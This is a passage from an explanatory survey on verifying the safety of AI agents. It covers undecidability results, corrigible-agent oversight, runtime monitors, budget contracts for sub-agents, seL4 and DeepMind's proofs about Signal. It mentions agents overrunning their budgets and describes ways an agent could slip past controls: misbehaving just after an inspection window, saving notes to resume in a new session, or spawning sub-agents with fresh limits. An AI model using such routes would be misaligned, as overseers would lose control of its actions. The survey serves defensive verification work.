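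Other kinds of rule are harder to decide, such as the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. The halting oracle can determine whether any one request gets an answer, but there are infinitely many possible requests, and checking them one at a time never ends. Pérez-Acle shows that deciding this rule takes a stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about programs that can themselves use the halting oracle. His confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds, also takes the stronger oracle. If the program has so far published less with one secret than with the other, it may be leaking the secret or just running more slowly.

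| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm compliance in every case? | Oracle that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No | Halting oracle |
| Publish the same output for either secret | No | No | The stronger oracle |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No | The stronger oracle |

A verifier with a halting oracle still cannot decide which programs with the same oracle will stop. A verifier with a stronger oracle could decide this, but not which programs with that stronger oracle will stop, and the same limit applies to every stronger oracle after that.

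Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this hierarchy to corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi designs an agent that puts deference to people ahead of its task. But an attacker might rewrite the agent, so Nayebi asks whether an overseer could tell if an arbitrary altered agent will ever do something catastrophic. The halting problem makes this impossible for an ordinary overseer. Nayebi proves that it remains impossible when the overseer has an oracle from any finite level of the hierarchy, provided there is no limit on how long the agent may run.

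The stronger result assumes that the agents can use the same oracle as the overseer. If only the overseer had a halting oracle, it could decide whether any ordinary agent would ever misbehave. Nobody can build such an oracle, so the assumption makes no practical difference to the overseer. Nayebi applies the theorem to proposed methods of overseeing powerful AI, such as having two AI models debate each other. By the paper's classification, an ordinary program can check the records of most of these methods. Access to those records therefore gives neither the overseer nor the agents any power that ordinary programs lack, so for these methods the theorem adds nothing to the original halting argument.

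The paper also mistakenly assigns the unsafe agents to the level that its own formula gives for the safe ones. The undecidability result does not depend on this assignment.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi also shows that a randomised test can check safety quickly if the overseer asks only about the next H steps and H is not too large compared with the description of the agent and its environment. The test simulates the agent many times and records how often it misbehaves. It adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated frequency is below one in four.

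The test requires simulating both the agent and its environment, so it needs an accurate world model. It also proves less than the paper states. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of misbehaving within H steps, but an agent that misbehaves in a fifth of its runs would usually pass.

More simulations cannot completely close this gap. An agent might choose random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its risk is zero exactly when no values make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for every formula. But as with the email classifier, about 3,000 runs without a violation would still show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand.

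Such an estimate also depends on the inputs used in the simulations, and Franco and Gershenson point out that an attacker can look for the rare input that works.

### Complexity and finite rulebooks

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on verification that comes from the amount of information a verifier has to handle. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but a list of a million coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

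In Hasan's paper, x is a record of one decision by an AI system, containing the input, the output and the policy it should follow. The paper assumes that a large share of all possible records comply with the policy, which implies that some compliant records are very complex. The theorem is that for any sound theory and any large enough n, the theory cannot prove, for any record x, both that x complies and that K(x) > n.

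Suppose a theory proved that printing some record takes a program of more than n bits, for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one of this form, then print the record. If the search instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020, because writing down n takes about 20. This program would print a record that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

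The theorem does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above some level of complexity. It concerns proofs that a record is both compliant and complex, and the theory cannot prove the complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed must stay below 30, and a record contains a million random bits of camera data and the output 20. The record is very complex, but a verifier can certify it just by comparing 20 with 30. Hasan suggests attaching a separate proof to each decision, which is sensible but also relies on complex records having proofs.

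Pérez-Acle considers rulebooks, which are fixed methods of certifying programs with evidence that a machine can check. For every sound rulebook, he constructs a safe program, q, that the rulebook fails to certify. The program contains a copy of the rulebook and can refer to its own code. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, then q would be unsafe, so a sound rulebook never certifies it. The search therefore never succeeds, and q is safe.

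Pérez-Acle built the program q for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was about 940 characters longer than its rulebook's checking code. No rulebook certified its q, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

However, the argument just given proves that q is safe if the rulebook is sound. A developer who accepts that the rulebook is sound could therefore add q to the list of approved programs. The new rulebook would miss a different safe program, so the list would never be complete, although no single safe program has to stay off every list.

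### Whether the theorems apply to real systems

Real computers have limited memory, so a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a verifier can follow the program until one of these happens. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable for an agent with three limits, as long as the verifier can recognise a dangerous request. The limits are on the length of the agent's context (the record it works from), the size of each value in the context and the running time of the agent's tools. Removing any one of these limits makes the problem undecidable.

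Even with all three limits, the calculation can take impractically long. If the context holds 100 entries and each can take ten values, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to check more than 10¹⁰⁰ contexts. Reading the agent's full description does not remove the difficulty in the worst case, because the problem is then PSPACE-complete. A fast general method for solving it would also quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

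Pérez-Acle finds a similar computational burden when programs have a time limit. He constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing otherwise. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes run for about as long as the time limit. He tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them. The one that simulated the program for the full time was right, and the seven faster ones failed at every time limit he tried.

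These are worst cases, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. For programs of 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none for programs of any length. But random programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write, especially if the agent is trying to get past the checker.

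Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that treating AI systems as finite machines does not solve the problem. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no procedure can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no verifier can certify every true claim about all finite machines at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle decide whether one fixed finite machine is safe, but objects that an AI that rewrites itself may become a different machine.

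This is a good objection to letting an AI rewrite itself without restriction and hoping to verify the result. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Turing's, rules out a procedure that works for all cases. A developer can still prove one claim about machines of every size, just as the ten-request proof covers runs of every length. The developer can also forbid the AI to change the part of the system that the proof is about.

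The theorems apply most directly to a checker that must judge any program an agent submits, and least to a system whose developers choose the design. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system together with its safety proof, because a system built first and analysed later may have no proof that anyone can find. An invariant also covers all of a system's huge number of states without listing them.

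### Four ways around the limit

One option is to restrict the class of programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every run to end. The second requirement is not enough by itself. A program could take a number k as input, simulate another program for k steps and misbehave if that program has stopped by then. Every run ends, but the program is safe for all k only if the simulated program never stops. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the proved operations. An agent limited to such operations is less flexible because it cannot run arbitrary code, and Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions.

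A developer can instead let people submit any program but accept only those that pass a cautious check. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires the program's author to supply the proof. Both approaches reject some safe programs, and how many depends on the rule and the check. When Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, his cautious methods certified 98.2% for safety. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could determine. A much cruder check, which rejected any model containing the forbidden action, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

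Rejecting safe programs matters less if developers know which ones they need. A checker must accept every program it has to allow and reject every program it has to forbid, but it can accept or reject the rest. If a company's agent only needs to produce sales reports from a fixed template, a checker that accepts only reports matching the template is enough, although it will also reject safe reports that someone may later want in another format.

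With a time limit, every rule in the table above becomes decidable if it covers only what happens before the deadline and, for rules about answers, only a fixed set of requests. The guarantee is much stronger if the system stops the program at the deadline. If an overseer inspects the first 1,000 steps and then lets the agent continue, the agent can misbehave at step 1,001. Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, enforces a limit by giving each transaction a computation budget. Enforcing a deadline rules out long tasks, and the deadline has to cover the whole task, because an agent can get around a limit on each session by saving its notes and resuming in a new one.

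The remaining option is to monitor the run and block forbidden actions as they come up. This avoids having to predict what the program will do, but the monitor must see every action, and it can enforce only rules whose violations show up in a finite record. It cannot enforce the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because an unanswered request could always be answered later. Blocking an action can also do damage. If the monitor stops a program after it has taken money out of one account but before it has paid the money into another, somebody has to repair the accounts.

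## How a proof is extended without starting again

Suppose the library wants a lower page limit for its children's section, has to obey a second set of rules from the city, and lets its agent create sub-agents. The existing theorem about its monitor covers none of these changes, but the library can extend the guarantee to the changed system without starting the proof again. It does this with general rules of logic, each of which adds its own premises.

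### Stricter contracts

David and colleagues, whose monitor keeps every record of admitted events within a contract, define when a contract C′ refines another contract C:

- Everything in scope under C′ is in scope under C.
- C allows every kind of event that C′ allows, and C′ forbids every kind that C forbids.
- No budget in C′ is larger than the same budget in C, and C′ tracks every resource that C tracks.
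- C permits every disclosure that C′ permits.
- Both contracts use the same rules to compute an event's cost and to list its flows of data.

Any record that satisfies C′ then also satisfies C. The proof takes two lines:

1. Each event in the record met the five conditions of C′, given the events before it.
2. Each condition of C′ implies the matching condition of C. For the budget, past costs plus this cost ≤ B′ ≤ B.

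If the library's main contract allows ten pages from three museums, a children's contract that allows five pages from two of those museums refines it. A monitor that enforces the children's contract therefore also enforces the main one.

The requirement about tracked resources is easy to overlook. A children's contract could set a limit of five pages but leave pages off its list of tracked resources. Five is less than ten, but the monitor would never check the limit, so the agent could fetch a thousand pages.

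Requiring equal costs is stricter than necessary. If C′ assigns every event at least as high a cost as C does, the total under C cannot exceed the total under C′, so the budget argument still works. The argument fails if C′ assigns lower costs, for example by counting a batch of twenty pages as one.

A contract that forbids everything refines every other contract, so refinement does not show that the agent can still do its job.

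### Two contracts at once

Suppose the security firm's client allows its agent 100 requests, and the firm's insurer allows 60. David and colleagues combine two contracts by keeping only the targets, events and disclosures that both permit, forbidding whatever either forbids, and taking the smaller budget. The combined limit is therefore 60, so a record with at most 60 requests meets both limits.

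This works only if both contracts count in the same way. Suppose the client counts pages and the insurer counts files, and each page comes with five images, so that fetching it costs six files. The definition takes the smaller number, 60, but it takes the counting rule from whichever contract comes first:

| First contract | Combined limit | Pages fetched | Files fetched | Client's limit (100 pages) | Insurer's limit (60 files) |
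|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's | 60 pages | 60 | 360 | Met | Broken |
| Insurer's | 60 files | 10 | 60 | Met | Met |

In the first row, the monitor correctly enforces a contract that allows six times the insurer's limit. The theorem rules this case out by requiring both contracts to track the same resources and use the same rules for costs and data flows.

The firm can meet that requirement by keeping two counters, one for pages and one for files. Each contract then lists a limit for both, and the limit for the unit it doesn't restrict is set too high to matter. The firm can also run two monitors one after the other and send a request only if both allow it. Each monitor counts in its own units, and blocking more requests can never push a record over its budget.

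David and colleagues prove that any record that meets the combined contract also meets each of the two contracts it combines. They do not claim the converse, but it follows from their definitions when the two contracts count in the same way. In that case, the combined contract blocks nothing that both parties would have permitted.

### Assumptions that depend on each other

The monitor theorem assumes that requests arrive one at a time, and the library can put a queue in front of the monitor to ensure this. The proof then has two parts. The first shows that the monitor keeps to the limit if requests arrive one at a time, and the second shows that the queue delivers them that way.

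The part about the monitor is an assume-guarantee contract. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes such a contract as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. If the library replaces its queue, it only has to prove that the new queue satisfies A.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves by contradiction that combining the parts this way is valid. Suppose the monitor and queue together had a run that broke the limit. The assumption would allow the queue's part of that run, because it allows everything the queue can do. The monitor could then break the limit while the assumption held, which contradicts the part already proved. The paper also shows that a suitable assumption exists whenever the whole system is safe, because a complete description of the queue is one. The method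 saves work only if somebody finds a much simpler assumption, such as "one at a time".

The argument needs more care when the components rely on each other. Suppose the queue releases the next request when the monitor signals that it has finished. The queue delivers one request at a time only if the monitor never signals early, and the monitor might signal correctly only if requests arrive one at a time. Proving "if A then B" and "if B then A" does not prove A or B, because both statements hold when A and B are false.

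People can make the same mistake. The company with the email agent might loosen its classifier because an employee reviews every message, while the employee approves whatever the classifier clears. The company and the employee would each do an adequate job if the other were careful.

For safety properties, two components can each be proved correct by relying on the other, if each relies only on the other's earlier steps. Suppose a queue behaves correctly at each step if a monitor has behaved correctly at all earlier steps, and the monitor relies on the queue in the same way. If either component ever failed, there would be a first failure, but every failure requires an earlier one, so neither ever fails. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which writes time explicitly into its invariants, credits Misra and Chandy with an argument of this kind in 1981. The argument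 does not work if each component relies on what the other does in the same step, because both can then fail at once.

It also does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the monitor's contract is to signal eventually if the queue eventually releases a request, and the queue's contract is to release a request eventually if the monitor eventually signals. If both wait forever, neither has broken its contract, and there is no first failure. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that programs running side by side finish, solves this by assigning each duty to a numbered layer. A component may wait only for duties in a lower layer than every duty it still has to fulfil, so components cannot wait for each other in a circle.

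### Systems that change while they run

An agent may create sub-agents, and its operator may replace a tool or the AI model. David and colleagues prove a theorem for such systems. Somebody first has to define which states of the system count as safe, and then show three things:

- **Start:** the system begins in a safe state.
- **Preservation:** every permitted change turns a safe state into another safe state.
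- **Bridge:** in a safe state, every record the system can produce satisfies the contract.

The system is then still in a safe state after any finite sequence of permitted changes, and all its records satisfy the contract. The proof is the same induction as for the request counter, with "safe state" as the invariant and changes to the system as the steps.

Suppose the library's contract allows ten pages in total, and each agent has its own monitor with its own limit. The library defines a state as safe if the monitors' limits add up to at most ten. It starts with one agent and a limit of ten, which is safe. The agent then creates two sub-agents, each with its own monitor and a fresh limit of ten. The limits now add up to 30, so this change does not preserve safety. If every new sub-agent can create two more, the total rises to 70 and then to 150, even though every monitor enforces its own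 limit correctly.

The preservation condition would hold if the library defined a state as safe whenever every agent has a monitor. Creating monitored sub-agents keeps the state safe under this definition, but the bridge condition fails because three monitored agents can fetch 30 pages between them. No definition of a safe state can satisfy all three conditions, because the changed system can break the contract.

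A single monitor with one counter for all the agents would solve the problem. If the agents run on separate machines and cannot share a counter, the parent can divide its budget instead. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts the parent's own use, and proves by induction over the tree of agents that total use stays within the original budget. For example, a parent with ten pages could use four and give three to each of two sub-agents. A program can check this division before any agent starts work.

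In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their budgets. Eleven involved a race that occurred when a parent agent delegated to several sub-agents at once. In a test that reproduced the race, a carelessly written program overspent in all 30 runs, while one with a properly locked counter never did. Khan also wrote a library in which a budget is a value that a program cannot copy, so the compiler rejects the careless version before it can run.

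An agent can exceed its share of a budget even when the budget is divided correctly. Ye and Tan found that the allocated budgets never exceeded the total in 50 trials, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that AI models process) used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count the tokens that a call to an AI model uses only when the call ends. It therefore has to reserve the largest possible amount in advance, and the proof then assumes that this estimate is high enough.

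Returning unused budget is also risky. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator that is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has crashed and reassigns A's payment to B, which makes a second payment. A's original request then goes through, making three payments in total, even though the allocated budgets never added up to more than two.

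In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a payment with an unknown outcome stays charged until authenticated evidence shows whether it happened. If no evidence arrives, the system permanently retires that unit, so the agents may have less to spend than the user intended. The proof also assumes that all payments pass through a trusted gateway and that records survive a crash. Zhu and Wang show that, even with these precautions, two workers separated by a network failure cannot both remain free to spend the same unallocated unit, because neither can tell whether the other has already spent it.

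The theorem about changing systems does not define a safe state. Whoever deploys the system must define it and prove preservation and the bridge. Because all of this work lies outside the theorem, David and colleagues call it an "adaptation assumption schema". They describe the result as "assumption plumbing", and they are right not to claim more, because the induction is easy compared with those tasks.

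They fill in the blank once, for a simplified system in which "safe" means that the monitor is switched on. That one monitor produces every record in the system, so the bridge follows from the original monitor theorem, and a change preserves safety if it leaves the monitor on. This version does not cover sub-agents with separate counters. The contract stays fixed in both versions, so neither covers an operator who raises the page limit halfway through a job.

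### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

The theorems so far assume that the monitor has all the information its decision depends on. If it doesn't, it can work with the set of states consistent with its observations, much like the simulated car in bad weather, and take only actions that are safe in all of them.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, test this idea on an agent that updates records held on two servers, A and B. Only one server is in charge at a time, and control can pass to the other server between updates. Sending an update to the wrong server is a violation. The system has three states: A is in charge, B is in charge, or a violation has occurred. The software around the agent can send the update to A, send it to B, or hold it.

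| What the software knows | Send to A | Send to B | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is in charge | Safe | Violation | Safe |
| B is in charge | Violation | Safe | Safe |
| Either may be in charge | Possible violation | Possible violation | Safe |

To find every situation from which the software can stay safe forever, we start with {A}, {B} and {A, B}, the sets that exclude a violation. We remove any set for which no action is sure to lead to a remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes. Here holding is always safe, so all three sets remain.

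Now suppose the software cannot hold updates and cannot detect which server is in charge after control may have switched. The first round removes {A, B}, because sending the update to either server might be wrong. The second round removes {A}. Sending the update to A is safe at that moment, but control may then switch undetected, which leads to {A, B}. The second round also removes {B} for the same reason, so no sets remain. The software therefore cannot guarantee safety, even if it starts with the right server identified.

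If the software can see which server is in charge before each update, {A} and {B} are each always followed by {A} or {B}. Both sets then remain, even without the option to hold.

Software can easily guarantee safety if it may hold every update forever, so Zhong and Zhu calculate separately when it can also guarantee that the work gets done. They ran 1,800 trials with three families of AI models. No violation occurred in the 428 trials of each set-up in which the AI model made only proposals that the analysis had allowed for. Software that could see which server was in charge, and had its other normal abilities, completed all 428 tasks, while software that could not see this completed none. But the researchers had programmed the software to hold whenever it did not know, so this result illustrates the theory more than it tests it. In another 22 trials of each set-up, the AI model made a proposal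 that the analysis had not allowed for, so the guarantee did not apply.

The AI model's proposals can reveal the state. Zhong and Zhu give another example with three states: 0, 1 and failure. In state 0, the action "left" changes nothing and "right" causes a failure. In state 1, the effects are reversed. Depending on its history, the model always proposes left or always proposes right, and the software can only carry out the proposal. Two of the four combinations of state and history never lead to failure: state 0 with a model that proposes left, and state 1 with a model that proposes right. If the software's information narrows the possibilities to these two, the first proposal shows which one holds.

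A developer might simplify this analysis by ignoring history and assuming that the agent could propose either action in either state. The list of possible proposals would still be complete, so the simplification cannot certify an unsafe system. But the calculation would remove both state 0 and state 1, because each has a proposal that causes failure, and would therefore reject a system that is safe.

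Keeping the necessary detail can take a lot of computation. A system with N possible states has up to 2ᴺ − 1 sets of states to consider, which is about a million for 20 states and 10¹⁵ for 50. An AI model could summarise the history instead, but Zhong and Zhu point out that such a summary is valid only if it keeps every distinction that affects which actions are safe. It would be hard to prove that an AI model's summary does this.

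The guarantee fails if the set omits the true state, which can happen if the developers left out a possible event. If there is a justified upper limit on the chance of such an error at each step, adding these limits gives an upper limit on the total risk, but only for a run of fixed length.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

A contract for a care-home robot can rarely guarantee that nothing will go wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, each with a guarantee that holds with some probability. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

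- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

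Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O),

where U, O and F stand for the three guarantees. With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. The formula does not require the layers to fail independently, but somebody has to measure each layer on the cases that the earlier layers let through.

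If developers know only how often each layer works overall, they can still subtract the failure rates from 1 to get a guaranteed minimum for how often all three layers work. The paper's overall rates of 95%, 90% and 92% give a minimum of 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.77.

Bensalem and colleagues try to improve this minimum by adding back the chance that each pair of layers fails together. With 2% for each pair, they get 0.83, which is an upper bound, although they call it a lower bound. Cases in which all three layers fail belong to all three pairs, so the sum adds them back once too often. The exact value in the paper's table, which corrects for triple failures, is 0.826. The product formula gives 0.857, although both are supposed to be the exact probability for the same robot. The product implies that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%. The figures are only illustrative,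 but a developer who used the faulty bound could overstate the safety of a real robot.

Refinement by making the first layer stricter never invalidates a logical guarantee about every permitted plan, but it can invalidate the measured success rate in a probabilistic contract. Suppose the operational layer handles 90 of 100 plans correctly, and the ten it fails on are all night visits. If a stricter user layer rejects 50 of the daytime plans, ten of the remaining 50 still fail, so the operational layer's success rate drops from 90% to 80%. Replacing the AI model can also invalidate measured success rates, and Bensalem and colleagues say developers would then have to measure all the probabilities again.

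Several problems of composition remain unsolved. The usual statistical limits assume independent tests, but each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Uncertainty also accumulates across layers. If each factor in the product could be off by two percentage points, the result could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.91. Finding reliable limits for a chain of layers that share one AI model is an open problem.

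The robot needs all three layers to work, so for given failure rates it is better if the layers fail on the same occasions. Shared failures can therefore help here, though they make a second proof checker less useful. Calculations that assume the layers fail independently may then understate the robot's safety, and a robot that is safe enough may fail to qualify.

Another open problem is that an ordinary contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is even slightly wrong. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the error, which requires a way to measure the error. This is simple for a speed limit, but nobody has a suitable way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning. For example, "Wake her if she needs water" and "wake her, she needs water" have almost the same wording but can lead to different actions.

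The architecture also covers only a single agent. The user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but a message from another agent may contain false information without giving any improper order. A suggested further layer would trace each instruction back to a person. This would show who was responsible for the instruction, but not whether the information that came with it was true.

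Their claim that safe deployment requires exactly this structure is weaker than it sounds. They argue convincingly that a robot cannot check its surroundings before it observes them, or its movements before it moves. But they count even a single program that makes all three checks at the right times as three layers with hidden boundaries. The remaining argument for separate layers is practical, since inspectors can test and measure each one on its own.

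## Programmes that widen verification in stages

seL4, the operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein's team verified in 2009, is the best precedent for widening a guarantee in stages. Over the next four years, the developers added proofs that either removed an assumption of the original proof or established a new property of the kernel.

### seL4 from source code to secrecy

The first proof covered about 8,700 lines of C. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed, executable version. They then proved that the detailed version refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the detailed version. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries.

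| Year | What the developers proved | What this made it unnecessary to assume | Main premises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The C code does only what the abstract specification allows | The C code has no errors | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware |
| 2011 | A program can change only data that its permissions cover | The specification protects data from tampering | As before, and someone sets the permissions correctly |
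| 2013 | The compiled kernel behaves as the C code does | The compiler and linker work correctly | Description of the processor, automatic solvers, assembly code |
| 2013 | A program learns about another's data only through permitted channels | The specification keeps secrets | As in 2011, and nobody uses timing to pass information |

Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein verified the compiled kernel by using automatic solvers to match the output of an ordinary version of the compiler GCC with the C code, function by function. This is easier than verifying a compiler, but the developers have to repeat the check whenever they compile a new version.

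The two security theorems concern the specification as much as the code. In 2009 nobody had proved that a kernel that met its specification would keep one program's data safe from another. Proving a second theorem about the same specification is a good way to test whether it describes the intended behaviour.

Secrecy was the hardest property to add, partly because refinement does not always preserve it. Suppose a specification lets a program display either 0 or 1, regardless of the value of a secret bit. A program that always displays the secret bit refines this specification, because it does only what the specification allows, but it leaks the secret. The seL4 developers had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification before the secrecy theorem could carry over to the C code. They also had to change the kernel, for example by giving each group of programs a fixed share of processor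 time.

The seL4 theorem does not cover timing. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small fast memory, so one program can time its own reads to find out which parts of the cache another has used. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on common processors that extract secrets this way. The seL4 developers had stated this limit five years earlier, but a customer who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure" might not have known.

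### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind took a much larger step in much less time with libsignal, the main implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal.

The verification firm Cryspen had already helped Signal's engineers with SPQR, a component that protects messages against future quantum computers. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs covered only the core of the new code. They run automatically when an engineer changes the code and give a warning if the change might make the program crash. Signal had also joined the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, in a project called Signal Shot. According to its slides, the foundation plans to verify the abstract protocol and the individual functions separately, and then connect the two.

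*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepMind system that verifies the compiled program instead of the source code. A human-guided agent writes specifications, and a team of agents searches for proofs. Lean's kernel checks each proof against the specification that people approved. The proofs concern a binary for AArch64, the type of processor found in most phones, so they need no assumption about the compiler, but they need a formal description of what each processor instruction does.

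The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. About 1.2 million of the Lean lines concern the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the binary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The work took four weeks.

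The proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and the procedure that keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The proved properties include forward secrecy, meaning a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, meaning the conversation becomes private again some time after the theft.

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways. A symbolic proof assumes encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any reasonably fast program, and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving one of the mathematical problems it is built on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs for Signal cover only attackers with ordinary computers.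 DeepMind's proof that the handshake stays secret from attackers with a quantum computer is only symbolic.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts read every specification, and that agents then audited the finished work and picked out about 1% of the codebase for a person to look at again. If "codebase" means all the Lean, that is some 65,000 lines. The kernel had already checked the proofs, so the second look is meant to find definitions or statements that don't mean what their authors intended. An agent that overlooks a misleading definition will not include it in the 1%, so the experts' own reading of the specifications is the more important safeguard.

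The team also tested whether its theorems could distinguish correct code from faulty code by putting two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the program. Wired's report, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), describes this less exactly as a test on older versions of Signal. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program breaks one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the program safe, which could fail for many reasons. It shows that the theorems are not vacuous and that they exclude at least these two faults. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

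### What the Signal proofs leave out

DeepMind verified the binary of a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the Signal app. The proofs cover conversations between two people but, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*, not group chats or people who use several devices. The researchers also assumed, without verifying the code, that some basic cryptographic functions are secure.

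Excluding key generation from the proof leaves a serious gap. If a faulty random-number generator could produce only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all in moments and read every message. Each theorem about what happens after the program receives a good key would still be true.

The verification also doesn't cover the app around the library. The app has to display decrypted messages, so malicious code in it could copy the text without breaking the encryption. Tom's Hardware makes this point a few paragraphs after saying the result means "Signal is safe".

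DeepMind also had a head start because people had already formally analysed parts of Signal's protocol, and few programs have such well-studied goals. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. The lab has not published what the four weeks cost.

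### Graded levels of assurance

Signal and seL4 have a boundary that engineers can describe well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, whose guaranteed safe AI architecture is supposed to cover the physical world too, expected developers to reach it gradually. They therefore graded each of its three parts. These are the levels for the world model:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the code |
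| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |

The scale for specifications also starts with no explicit specification. Higher levels replace a learned judgement of what is acceptable with statements that people can read and audit, and the top level specifies everything people could want in any situation. The scale for verifiers starts with no numerical guarantee, moves through testing and statistical estimates to proved limits on the probability of harm, and ends with proof.

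A system's assurance depends on all three levels together. If nobody has inspected the simulator, even a flawless proof from the best possible verifier applies only to the simulator. A system can also rank high on the first scale and low on another. The program that forwards at most ten web requests belongs at or near the top of the first scale, since its limit holds whatever the websites do and it needs no model of the web. It can do without a model because its specification ignores how the requests affect people.

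The scales help a developer see which part to improve next, but some steps take far more work than others. Experts could audit a model of a warehouse cart's brakes in an afternoon. Deriving the same model from the laws of physics would be a research project, and might add little assurance beyond what a month of braking tests would provide.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple also led the largest public attempt to build this architecture. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, launched Safeguarded AI with a budget of £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act in a particular field only if its actions come with a checkable guarantee.

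ARIA's plan had three parts. The first was a set of shared tools, including languages for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. The second was machine learning, for which ARIA meant to give £18 million to a single organisation to train AI systems to write the models and proofs. In the third, teams would apply the results in fields such as energy and telecommunications and show that a guarantee was worth paying for.

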